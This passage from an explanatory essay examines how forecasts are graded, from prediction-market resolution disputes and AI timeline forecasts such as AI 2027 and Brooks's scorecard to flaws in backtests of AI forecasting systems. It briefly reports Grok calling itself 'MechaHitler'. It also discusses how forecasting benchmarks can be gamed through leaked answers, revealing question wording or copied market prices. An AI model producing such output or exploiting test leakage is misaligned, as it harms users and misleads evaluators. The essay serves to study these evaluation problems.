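After the Strategy dispute, Galaxy Research, which studies cryptocurrency markets, proposed that Polymarket should lock its criteria when a market opens. This would have protected traders from the late note, but it would not have helped with Iran, where traders could see the word "permanent" from the start and still disagreed. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* illustrates how hard it is to anticipate everything with the example of a market on whether Iran's leader will be "prevented from fulfilling his duties", where it is unclear whether getting stuck in a lift and missing a meeting would count.

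Polymarket's rival Kalshi leaves such cases to its own staff. Traders then know who is responsible for the decision, but the exchange is judging contracts it wrote itself. An independent panel, named in advance and barred from betting, would be better than either arrangement for large markets, but probably too expensive for the millions of small ones.

Despite these problems, fixed rules prevent much of the reinterpretation that raised Kurzweil's hit rate. He could not have counted a wearable music player as a computer "embedded" in clothing if he and an opponent had agreed beforehand on what "embedded" meant. The remaining choices mostly come earlier, when someone decides which questions to ask and which bets to accept. Caplan publishes the bets he makes, but a list of those he declined would help readers judge how selective he has been.

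## How AI timeline forecasts have been graded

Most forecasts of when AI will match human abilities appeared in articles, books and blog posts rather than in bets or tournaments. They usually lack resolution criteria, so graders have to deal with unclear wording as well as with the many predictions that have not come due.

### An early audit and its error

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Stuart Armstrong, who later organised the regrading of Kurzweil's predictions, reduced each date to a single year. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the stated year if someone gave a date with a 50% chance. He did not adjust dates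 for AI slightly weaker or stronger than a human.

Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so all 15 predictions that had come due were failures. With no successes to compare them with, Armstrong and Sotala could only look for patterns in the predictions. Experts often disagreed by fifty years, so many of them had to be wrong whatever happened. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's.

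That comparison was based on a misread spreadsheet. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) reported the mistake for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The spreadsheet had a column called "expert authority", which marked predictions based on an expert's unexplained judgement, either the predictor's own or someone else's. The spreadsheet did not record which predictors were experts. The column had 62 entries, the same as the number of experts in Armstrong and Sotala's paper. Five people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both of the groups being compared, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

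Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the predictor's field. Some researchers work specifically on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of what people can do.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date in predictions made since 2000 is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, although each group is small. AI Impacts found a similar difference after removing duplicates, survey averages and other unsuitable entries, which left 65 predictions. The difference doesn't show which group is more accurate, since people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it.

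AI Impacts also interpreted the statements differently. Under Armstrong's midpoint rule, "within about 100 years" could be recorded as 50 years earlier than "in about 100 years", though the two speakers probably meant much the same thing. Grace could find the original error only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data.

### The pace of AI 2027

A forecaster who predicts intermediate steps can be graded before the final date. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI takes over programming at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy, and it includes many figures for 2025 and 2026 that others can check. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-author Eli Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation.

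In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the first year of the AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They calculated a "pace of progress" multiplier rather than a hit rate. The multiplier is 1 if events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 if they moved half as fast. Like an error measured in years, it automatically gives credit for near misses.

OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached it in October. The rise took about six months instead of about two, so the multiplier is 2/6, or 0.33. The dates are given only to the month, so counting to the end of June and the start of October would give 3/6, or 0.5.

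For a test score, a grader can instead compare the predicted and actual gains. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or 0.19 of the predicted gain. The best score reached about 81% by the end of the year, so the result depended heavily on when the forecast was graded. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, reaching an annual rate of about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion.

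Lifland and Kokotajlo had 15 such numbers, and the summary depended on how they averaged them:

| Method | Share of the predicted pace |
|---|---|
| Average within each category, then across categories | 58–66% |
| Mean of the 15 predictions | 75% |
| Median of the 15 predictions | 84% |

Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly as predicted. If those seven had averaged 95% of the predicted pace, for example, the other eight could have averaged only 57.5% and the overall mean would still have been 75%. The AI Futures Project preferred the category averages, and its headline figure was 65%. It explained that most of its uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and that it can measure those abilities directly.

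That is a sensible reason, and the choice made the scenario look less accurate. But the forecasters made it after they knew the results, and the choice affects their next forecast. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated programming to superintelligence runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those times by 0.65 moves the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029, the dates Lifland and Kokotajlo give before other adjustments. Dividing by 0.84 would move it only to between May 2027 and July 2028.

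An error in a graph meant that one forecast could be graded in two ways. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length, in human working time, of the longest coding tasks that AI systems can complete at least 80% of the time. This length was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous graph they had originally published. The first figure is a better test of the model, but the second matters more for a public track record because it tests the curve that readers saw.

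Another number was the forecasters' own estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research. After publishing the scenario, they lowered their estimate for early 2025, so their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old one for the start of the year. This part of the scenario therefore appeared well behind schedule.

### Grading a story by its spirit

The scenario also contains many predictions without numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that most of these were on pace, but did not count them. They had predicted that programmers would instruct AI agents through workplace chat programs such as Slack and Teams. They found little sign of this, but judged "the spirit of the prediction" correct because agents were working more independently.

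They graded other predictions more strictly. The scenario has the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they put the real lead at zero to two months. They also admitted that a passage about training AI to follow a written specification was an easy prediction, because companies were already doing this in April 2025. They left open whether the scenario was right that incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 would no longer happen unless users provoked them, since in 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed.

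In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's authors tried to get the most important points right but had to fill in details they considered unlikely. This is unavoidable in a story. A fair grader would count only the important points, but someone has to list them before the events. Otherwise, anyone could dismiss a failed prediction as a detail.

The outside grades are informal. One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's post would have put the scenario's accuracy at 75–80% and found the official grade fair. Another gave a B or B− to the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently", which they took to mean every day or week. That reader also complained that the graders had narrowed the leader's advantage to two months without saying which company was leading.

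The grade rose in August 2026, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace. The two grades cover different lists of predictions, because the AI Futures Project had dropped older ones, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and computing power for late 2025. Dropping the poor SWE-bench result would raise the average, but dropping computing power, which was mostly on schedule, could lower it. Publishing the new grade for both lists would have shown how much of the rise came from events rather than from the change of list.

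The forecasters' largest error was about public attention to AI, which they had measured with a survey. They now wonder whether a different measure would have been better, since AI seems much more prominent than it was a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters rarely question a measure that makes their forecasts look accurate. They also conceded that they seemed to have been wrong about China merging its AI projects in mid-2026.

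### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, who led a robotics group at MIT and has founded several robot companies, has kept a similar record as a sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He dated each predicted event "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. A year later, Brooks (2019) added colours for the verdicts: green for accurate, red for too pessimistic and blue for too optimistic.

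Of the 18 predictions about cars, 15 are "no earlier than" and three are "not in my lifetime". Only one has a latest date, so the other 17 stay correct if the event never happens. A prediction can therefore be graded correct even if it was far off. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and some readers called him a pessimist. In 2025 the share was below 8.5%. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counts the prediction as correct but adds that it was "probably wildly optimistic".

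Driverless taxis pose the most serious challenge to Brooks's record. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area, before 2032. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he predicted. He still doesn't count the prediction as wrong. In 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that resemble what he said would take longer but differ from what companies had promised.

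Brooks has a reasonable argument. In his 2019 review he wrote that "truly driverless" meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". Waymo's cars ask remote staff for help when they can't handle a situation. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many stopped at dark traffic lights to wait for a person's confirmation and blocked the junctions. Brooks also finds that the cars choose where to pick him up and rarely stop right at his house.

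But the remote staff give instructions such as where to go next, and Brooks accepts that this is different from a driver taking back the wheel. In his 2018 note beside the prediction, he described the service as what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis "can do today". Passengers in San Francisco can now order something close to that in a car with nobody at the wheel. An impartial grader would probably mark the prediction too pessimistic, or at best a near miss.

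His later treatment of a similar prediction weakens his case further. He had said that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In mid-2026 he decided that services with remote helpers could count towards the 50. This made the prediction easier to refute, but it remained very safe because Waymo expected to be in only ten cities by the end of that year. Under the same definition, the 2032 prediction would very likely fail.

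Brooks had also predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He now says that large language models fulfilled this, although he himself explains that they are built on deep learning, which uses networks with many layers of simple units. He reads "beyond deep learning" loosely here but "driverless" strictly, and both readings improve his score. He admits that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models and that he was lucky with the date.

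Others have also declared the sceptics right too early. After the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) suggested that the sceptics might feel "ultimately validated". Cruise, the company at the centre of that episode, did close, but by August 2025 Waymo had an estimated 1,800 cars in five cities. The optimists' record is worse. Brooks lists 20 predictions about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. He counts none of the 18 that have come due as fulfilled, though some might count as late successes under his looser definition.

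### Short deadlines and open verdicts

Each edition of the annual State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The report's authors grade them a year later and give a reason for each verdict. They have graded 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if partial hits get no credit, 57% if they get half credit and 67% if they get full credit.

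A prediction earns a partial hit if, for example, it got the trend right but named the wrong company. Partial hits have become much more common, making up 8 of the first 59 predictions and 5 of the 10 made in 2025. The hit rate for 2025 alone is 20%, or 45% if partial hits get half credit.

The authors count predictions that come true late as misses. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. They marked this as a miss in 2019, although chips were central to US export controls by 2022. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training one model, and they marked this as a miss too, although it later came true.

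They argue that 48% is better than it sounds because most of the predictions were about unlikely events. That is plausible, but they give no base rates or rival forecasts to check it against.

Graders of longer-range forecasts have to leave many verdicts open. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible. Two years later one reader graded eight of its predictions, finding three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The open predictions included AGI by 2027, the essay's main claim. The result could be reported as 3 out of the 4 judged or 3 out of all 8, but neither figure is a hit rate, because "on track" is itself a forecast.

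The prediction of Aschenbrenner's that the grader marked wrong was that open-source models, which anyone can download, would fade and leave US companies with a lasting advantage. The grader put the best open models only three to six months behind the most advanced models. Aschenbrenner was right on a narrower reading, that the most advanced models would remain private. The grader chose the broader reading because the essay's policy advice depended on it, and said the verdict would change if the gap grew beyond 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Stating this condition in advance makes it harder for the grader to defend the verdict if the evidence turns against it.

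### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Forecasters avoided most of these problems in a survey by the website AI Digest, which asked for numbers that would be known at the end of 2025. It attracted 421 people. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
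| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

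Because the answers are numbers, readers can see the size and direction of each error and compare the forecasts with a simple prediction that nothing would change. The median forecast was closer than that prediction on revenue and all five tests, though only narrowly on SWE-bench, where it missed by 7 points and the no-change prediction would have missed by about 9. On public concern, the no-change prediction would have been much closer.

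*AI 2027* forecast $18 billion for the leading company alone, while the survey's median respondent expected $16 billion for three companies together. The *AI 2027* forecast was much closer to the actual result, although it was published later and may have drawn on newer figures. Both forecasts were too optimistic about SWE-bench.

The respondents did less well when they had to give probabilities. They estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in each of four areas, but one question was void because OpenAI stopped using the category. The median forecasts for the other three were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for biological and similar weapons, and all three levels rose. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to say much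 about skill.

Some difficulties remained even though the questions were set in advance. The starting figure for revenue was several months old, and the organisers updated some test scores weeks after the survey opened. The RE-Bench result came from a single model on five of the seven tasks, so another model might have scored higher.

Half of the respondents expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their forecasts for 2025 were about as accurate as those of people who expected it later, so a good score on short-term forecasts like these is weak evidence for either view of when AGI will arrive.

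### Scoring a forecaster who changes the date

Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something new, but a forecaster who has given several dates can later point to the best one. A record of every forecast prevents this. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, mostly with links to what they said at the time:

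| Forecast in force | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

One fair method is to average the errors of each person's forecasts, much as the IARPA tournament averaged scores over every day a question was open. Here, a forecast that gives only a year counts as the middle of that year. If AGI arrives at the end of 2027, Kokotajlo's errors are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 3.0 years, which average 1.1, and Lifland's average is 11.1. If AGI arrives at the start of 2035 instead, the averages are 6.6 years for Kokotajlo and 5.4 for Lifland. With these four dates, Kokotajlo has the smaller average error if AGI arrives before about early 2034.

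If AGI arrives at the end of 2027, grading only the latest forecast would give Kokotajlo an error of 3.0 years and Lifland an error of 7.0 years. Grading only the first forecast would give them errors of 0.5 and 22.5 years. An average gives Lifland credit for moving towards earlier dates after 2023 while still counting the years when Lifland's forecast was 2050.

Graders must also compare forecasts of the same kind. *AI 2027* is named for its authors' most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later because they thought AGI might take much longer than expected. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated the change. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, but the newspapers' method gives about three and a half.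 The authors explained the difference in a prominent note added to the scenario in November 2025. A grader should use the median throughout, so that the authors can't claim success with the most likely year if AGI comes in 2027 and with the median if it comes later.

During 2026 the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI, to arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

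Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. They calculated that AI was responsible for a 1.7x speed-up, which put the real world five months ahead of their scenario. Three months earlier, the speed-up from AI had been one of the measures on which the world seemed furthest behind it.

The new estimate also counts against their model. Even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November. If the estimate is right, that forecast earns a Brier score of at least 0.92, where the worst possible is 1. Lifland and colleagues reported the failure themselves and looked for its causes. In the title of their update, they say that the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "After All". If it does, their record should also include the later dates they gave before returning to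 2027.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many people revised their forecasts in response to the same METR report. These revisions are therefore not independent. Mowshowitz also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many others remain sceptical.

The AI Futures Project also changed what its dates mean. In August it announced that its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as technically possible, whereas it had previously implied that they allowed for deliberate slowdowns. The new condition is clear enough to apply to forecasts made since then, but it shouldn't excuse earlier ones if governments or companies slow AI down. The November forecast assumes no "substantial deliberate slowdown", so whoever grades it will have to decide what counts as substantial.

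### One standard for optimists and sceptics

Disputes about AGI forecasts are especially hard to settle because the term has no fixed meaning. Suppose that at the end of 2027 AI systems do almost all the research at the leading companies, but no robot can reliably clean a house. People who had predicted a superhuman AI researcher by then could correctly say they were right about AGI. So could people who had predicted that AGI would not have arrived, if they used the AI Digest survey's definition, which requires machines to do every job better and more cheaply than humans.

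Similarly, optimists and sceptics can both already cite current systems in support of their forecasts. Epoch AI quotes Patel's remark that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. Epoch AI largely agrees, but notes that revenue has grown faster than even optimistic forecasters expected, which is evidence against his view.

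People can agree about the next test score and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize and expects AGI to take several decades. A crucial difference is how much each thinks benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI. Erdil can accept a rapid rise in scores without changing his date, so a grader needs to ask him for other predictions that would distinguish his view from Lifland's.

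A grader can check for favouritism by applying both a literal reading and a generous one to everybody:

| Prediction | Literal reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: programmers instruct AI agents through Slack or Teams | Mostly wrong | Right |
| Brooks: no driverless taxis with free choice of stops before 2032 | Not yet refuted, if remote help disqualifies Waymo | Wrong |
| Brooks: a next big thing "beyond deep learning" from 2023 to 2027 | Not yet fulfilled | Right |
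| State of AI Report: over $1 billion spent on training one model within a year | Wrong | Right, but late |

A generous reading accepts a loose match between a prediction's words and events, which hurts a sceptic who said that something would not happen. Lifland and Kokotajlo used the generous reading for the first prediction. Brooks used the literal reading for taxis and the generous one for language models, while the State of AI Report used the literal one. A grader who uses either reading throughout will grade at least one of Brooks's predictions less favourably than he did.

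Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this prediction precisely enough to be proved true or false, and gives it about a 6% chance. That 6% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.004 if the restated prediction fails and 0.88 if it comes true. Anthropic may have meant something easier to achieve, but that objection won't carry much weight unless Anthropic raises it before the deadline.

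## Accuracy claims for AI systems that forecast

AI systems now make forecasts too, and the companies that build them publish accuracy figures, much as futurists do. Most of these systems combine a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a program that gives it search tools and guides its research. Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one made by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It ran for five minutes, cited 212 sources, cost $8 and answered 7%. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The answers are close, but nobody can check them until 2040, so developers test their systems on questions that can be settled sooner.

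### Past questions and live questions

In a live test, the system forecasts events that have not happened yet, and the developer waits to see what happens. In a backtest, or "pastcasting", the developer takes questions that already have answers, withholds everything published after a chosen date, and asks the system to forecast from that date. A backtest can produce a score immediately, which helps a developer choose between versions of a system.

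In a live test, an organiser such as Metaculus usually picks the questions before anyone knows the answers and resolves them afterwards. In a backtest, the developer picks the questions after the events. Some developers take both the questions and the answers from forecasting platforms. Others have a language model write questions from news articles, so the question and its answer come from the same article.

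*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, a paper by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, examines the weaknesses of backtests. One is that suitable questions are running out. They have to resolve between the end of the model's training data and the test, and that period is getting shorter as developers train on more recent data and replace their models faster. The remaining questions also cover shorter periods, so they provide less evidence about long-range forecasting.

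### Questions that give away their answers

In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, which she would have done in 2026. If a backtest run in 2025 includes that question, the answer has to be "no", because nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by then. A system that knows the test date can work this out without forecasting.

The researchers found the same flaw in published tests. In one dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early. In another, at least 10% were trivial for a system that knew when they had resolved. A developer can avoid the problem by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

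Questions written from news articles have a different flaw. They can give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, so a system that recognises this kind of question can guess "yes". The researchers estimated that over 90% of the dataset was similarly overspecific, though they admit this is a subjective judgement.

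Researchers also measured how much the wording of the questions revealed about the answers. They trained a small language model from 2021 on some of the questions and tested it on later ones without giving it any news. It got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. It had no information about events in 2024, so it must have been using patterns in the questions. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, it got only 55% and 59% right, which suggests that the wording of questions people write in advance reveals much less.

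Question sets written from news articles also omit some fair questions. If a company closes early in 2025, reporters soon stop writing about it. A forecaster in 2024 might have been asked for the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been $0, but a model that writes questions from later articles is unlikely to produce that question.

### Leakage through search results and training data

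Forecasting systems need to search for news, so developers running a backtest tell the search engine to return only pages from before a certain date. These filters often let later information through. In one test, a search for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, was limited to January to September of that year but returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned the prize. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and sidebars and comments can contain recent news.

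Developers can filter out pages that plainly contain information from after the forecast date, but they will miss some. Filtering can also make the test too easy, because a removed page may, before it was updated, have contained misleading evidence that a forecaster at the time would have had to deal with.

A page with a correct date can still leak information through its position in the results, because today's search engine ranks old pages by what people now find interesting. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began. A search for "Yamal" in pages from the first half of 2022 returned a discussion of Lamine Yamal, a 14-year-old footballer then known only to readers of a Barcelona fan forum. This kind of leak is harder to fix than a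 wrong date, because the developer would need an old search engine as well as old pages.

Training data can also leak outcomes into a backtest. Developers publish a "knowledge cutoff", the date a model's knowledge is supposed to end, as a guide for users rather than a guarantee. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November. This doesn't prove that its training data ran past October, because the press had discussed a possible November visit that month and the model might have guessed the day. A safer backtest uses only events after the model's release.

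### Copied forecasts and lucky bets

A system can also score well by copying people. Prediction market questions come with public prices, and some have been open for years. On Manifold, for example, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A system that finds the current price and repeats it will match the human crowd, but its score won't measure its own judgement. The researchers suggest giving every system the market price and measuring how much its forecasts improve on that price.

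Correlated questions create another problem, because one lucky guess can raise the score on many of them. A system asked in September 2024 about American politics in 2025 should allow for either candidate winning the presidential election. If it instead assumes one winner, it has about an even chance of doing very well on every question that depends on the result.

The researchers illustrate this with a hidden coin toss that decides whether every event in a test has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of happening. They use a logarithmic score, but Brier scores show the same pattern:

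| Forecast for every event | Expected score if the chance is 2/3 | Expected score if the chance is 1/3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who says 1/2 has the best average score but will almost never come first in a long test, since one of the other two will have guessed the coin toss correctly. A prize for first place therefore rewards gambling, even under a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts on average. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning. It is unclear whether language models do anything similar, but a leaderboard of many systems will tend to put lucky ones at the top. Testing each system over several separate periods would show which ones had been lucky.

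### Scores from different question sets

Developers often advertise a Brier score on its own, but readers can compare two systems' scores only if both systems answered the same questions. A forecaster who always states the base rate scores 0.09 if 10% of the events happen and 0.25 if half of them do. A system that scores 0.10 when 10% of the events happen has therefore done worse than this simple rule, while one that scores 0.20 when half of them happen has done better.

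A single score on a mixed set of questions hides which kind a system forecasts well. Suppose half the questions have a base rate of 50% and half have a base rate of 5%. A system that forecasts the rare events perfectly but gives only the base rate on the other questions scores 0.125. A system that gives only the base rate for the rare events but improves its score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10 overall, so it looks better. But someone who wants warnings of rare disasters should choose the first system.

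Calibration can't replace the Brier score when grading forecasts, because a perfectly calibrated forecast can be uninformative. If one of 100 cardinals will become pope, a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which cardinals are more likely to be chosen. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster is less well calibrated but more useful, and has a slightly better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

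### The 2024 claim of a superhuman forecaster

Several of these problems came up in a dispute over *LLMs are superhuman forecasters*, a 2024 paper about large language models (LLMs) published by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. The center's researchers used a filter to discard search results that obviously contained information from after the forecast date.

Danny Halawi, who had led an earlier study of forecasting with language models, questioned whether GPT-4o's knowledge ended at its stated cutoff. Nikos Bosse, Peter Mühlbacher and two colleagues published a reply to papers that claimed superhuman forecasting. The following year, the researchers in Zurich and Tübingen examined both weak points by testing GPT-4o and giving examples of pages that a filter would miss. Halawi's earlier study had such a flaw too, as 3.8% of the questions in the dataset it produced had resolved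 early.

The critics did not prove that the center's system had seen the answers, and *Pitfalls* concedes that there is no proof that the flaws it describes inflated anyone's results. But showing that a system beat people requires a test in which it couldn't have known the outcomes, and a backtest with a search engine that leaks later information doesn't meet that requirement. In the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus compared ten leading bots (automated forecasters) with a team of professionals on live questions, and the professionals won clearly. That contest did not include the center's system, but it makes the center's claim to have beaten people harder to believe.

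### A benchmark built by a competitor

FutureSearch, the company whose system forecast the rate of colds, also runs a backtest, Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3), which gives every system the same frozen copy of the web to search. Epoch AI describes a version with 1,907 resolved questions, 1,515 with yes-or-no answers and 392 with numerical ones. FutureSearch now lists 2,386 questions, of which 371 are numerical, so it must have removed or reclassified some numerical questions as well as adding new questions.

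FutureSearch's own system ranks first with a Brier score of 0.116. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is second with 0.120, and the last of the nine entries scores 0.149. Epoch AI leaves the first-place system out of its chart because it combines several runs, including some by Claude Opus 5, and so isn't directly comparable to the single models ranked below it.

FutureSearch checked for leakage because Claude Opus 5 might have seen some outcomes. The questions start from dates in late April or May 2026, and the model's cutoff is in May. FutureSearch asked it about five events from that month, including the Kentucky Derby and the Eurovision Song Contest, and it got all five wrong. Its lead was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff, and it was not unusually certain of its answers. FutureSearch also reviewed the model's biggest wins and found that the model's key sources all predated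 the questions.

These checks make it unlikely that the model had memorised answers, but it may still have benefited from more recent knowledge. Claude Opus 5 knew the news of early 2026, while training for the two lowest-ranked models probably ended in June and July 2025. FutureSearch acknowledges that this may help a model search better. Later information could also leak through the search tool. For the previous edition, BTF-2, FutureSearch ran a live search and then removed every page of which it had no frozen copy. This removes new pages, but the old ones are still listed in today's order, which is the problem that the searches for "wuhan" revealed. If BTF-3 works the same way, it has the same weakness.

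The figure of 0.116 is hard to interpret because the leaderboard includes neither human forecasters nor a base-rate forecast. The BTF-2 scores are easier to interpret because FutureSearch broke them down as Mandel and Barnes did for the Canadian intelligence analysts. FutureSearch's own system scored 0.119, with a discrimination of 0.081 and a calibration error of 0.002. The variance of the outcomes, which is also the score for always stating the base rate, was therefore 0.119 + 0.081 − 0.002, or about 0.20. The system's discrimination accounted for 41% of this variance, compared with 76% for the Canadian analysts. This does not show that the analysts were better, since FutureSearch deliberately chose hard questions and the analysts' questions may have been easy.

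A company that builds the test, chooses the questions and enters its own system has many chances to favour itself, even unintentionally. FutureSearch has released the questions, so outsiders can check them, but it has not yet published its paper on the benchmark. Its results in tests run by others show that it is a strong forecaster, though not always the strongest. It came second of 284 in Metaculus's summer 2026 bot tournament, and its best entry is 19th of 506 on ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs.

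### ForecastBench

ForecastBench uses unresolved questions. Some, such as whether a share price will rise by a certain date, are made by filling in templates with public data. The rest come from four forecasting platforms, including Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. Developers can't choose easy questions or see the answers, and the template questions need little judgement to resolve.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The most accurate came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, would occur by chance 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters'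 median on the market questions.

The institute points out a large weakness in the comparison, which is that the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024 and so have not forecast the same events as the newest systems. The institute adjusts for question difficulty, but this involves an extrapolation that becomes less reliable every year. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

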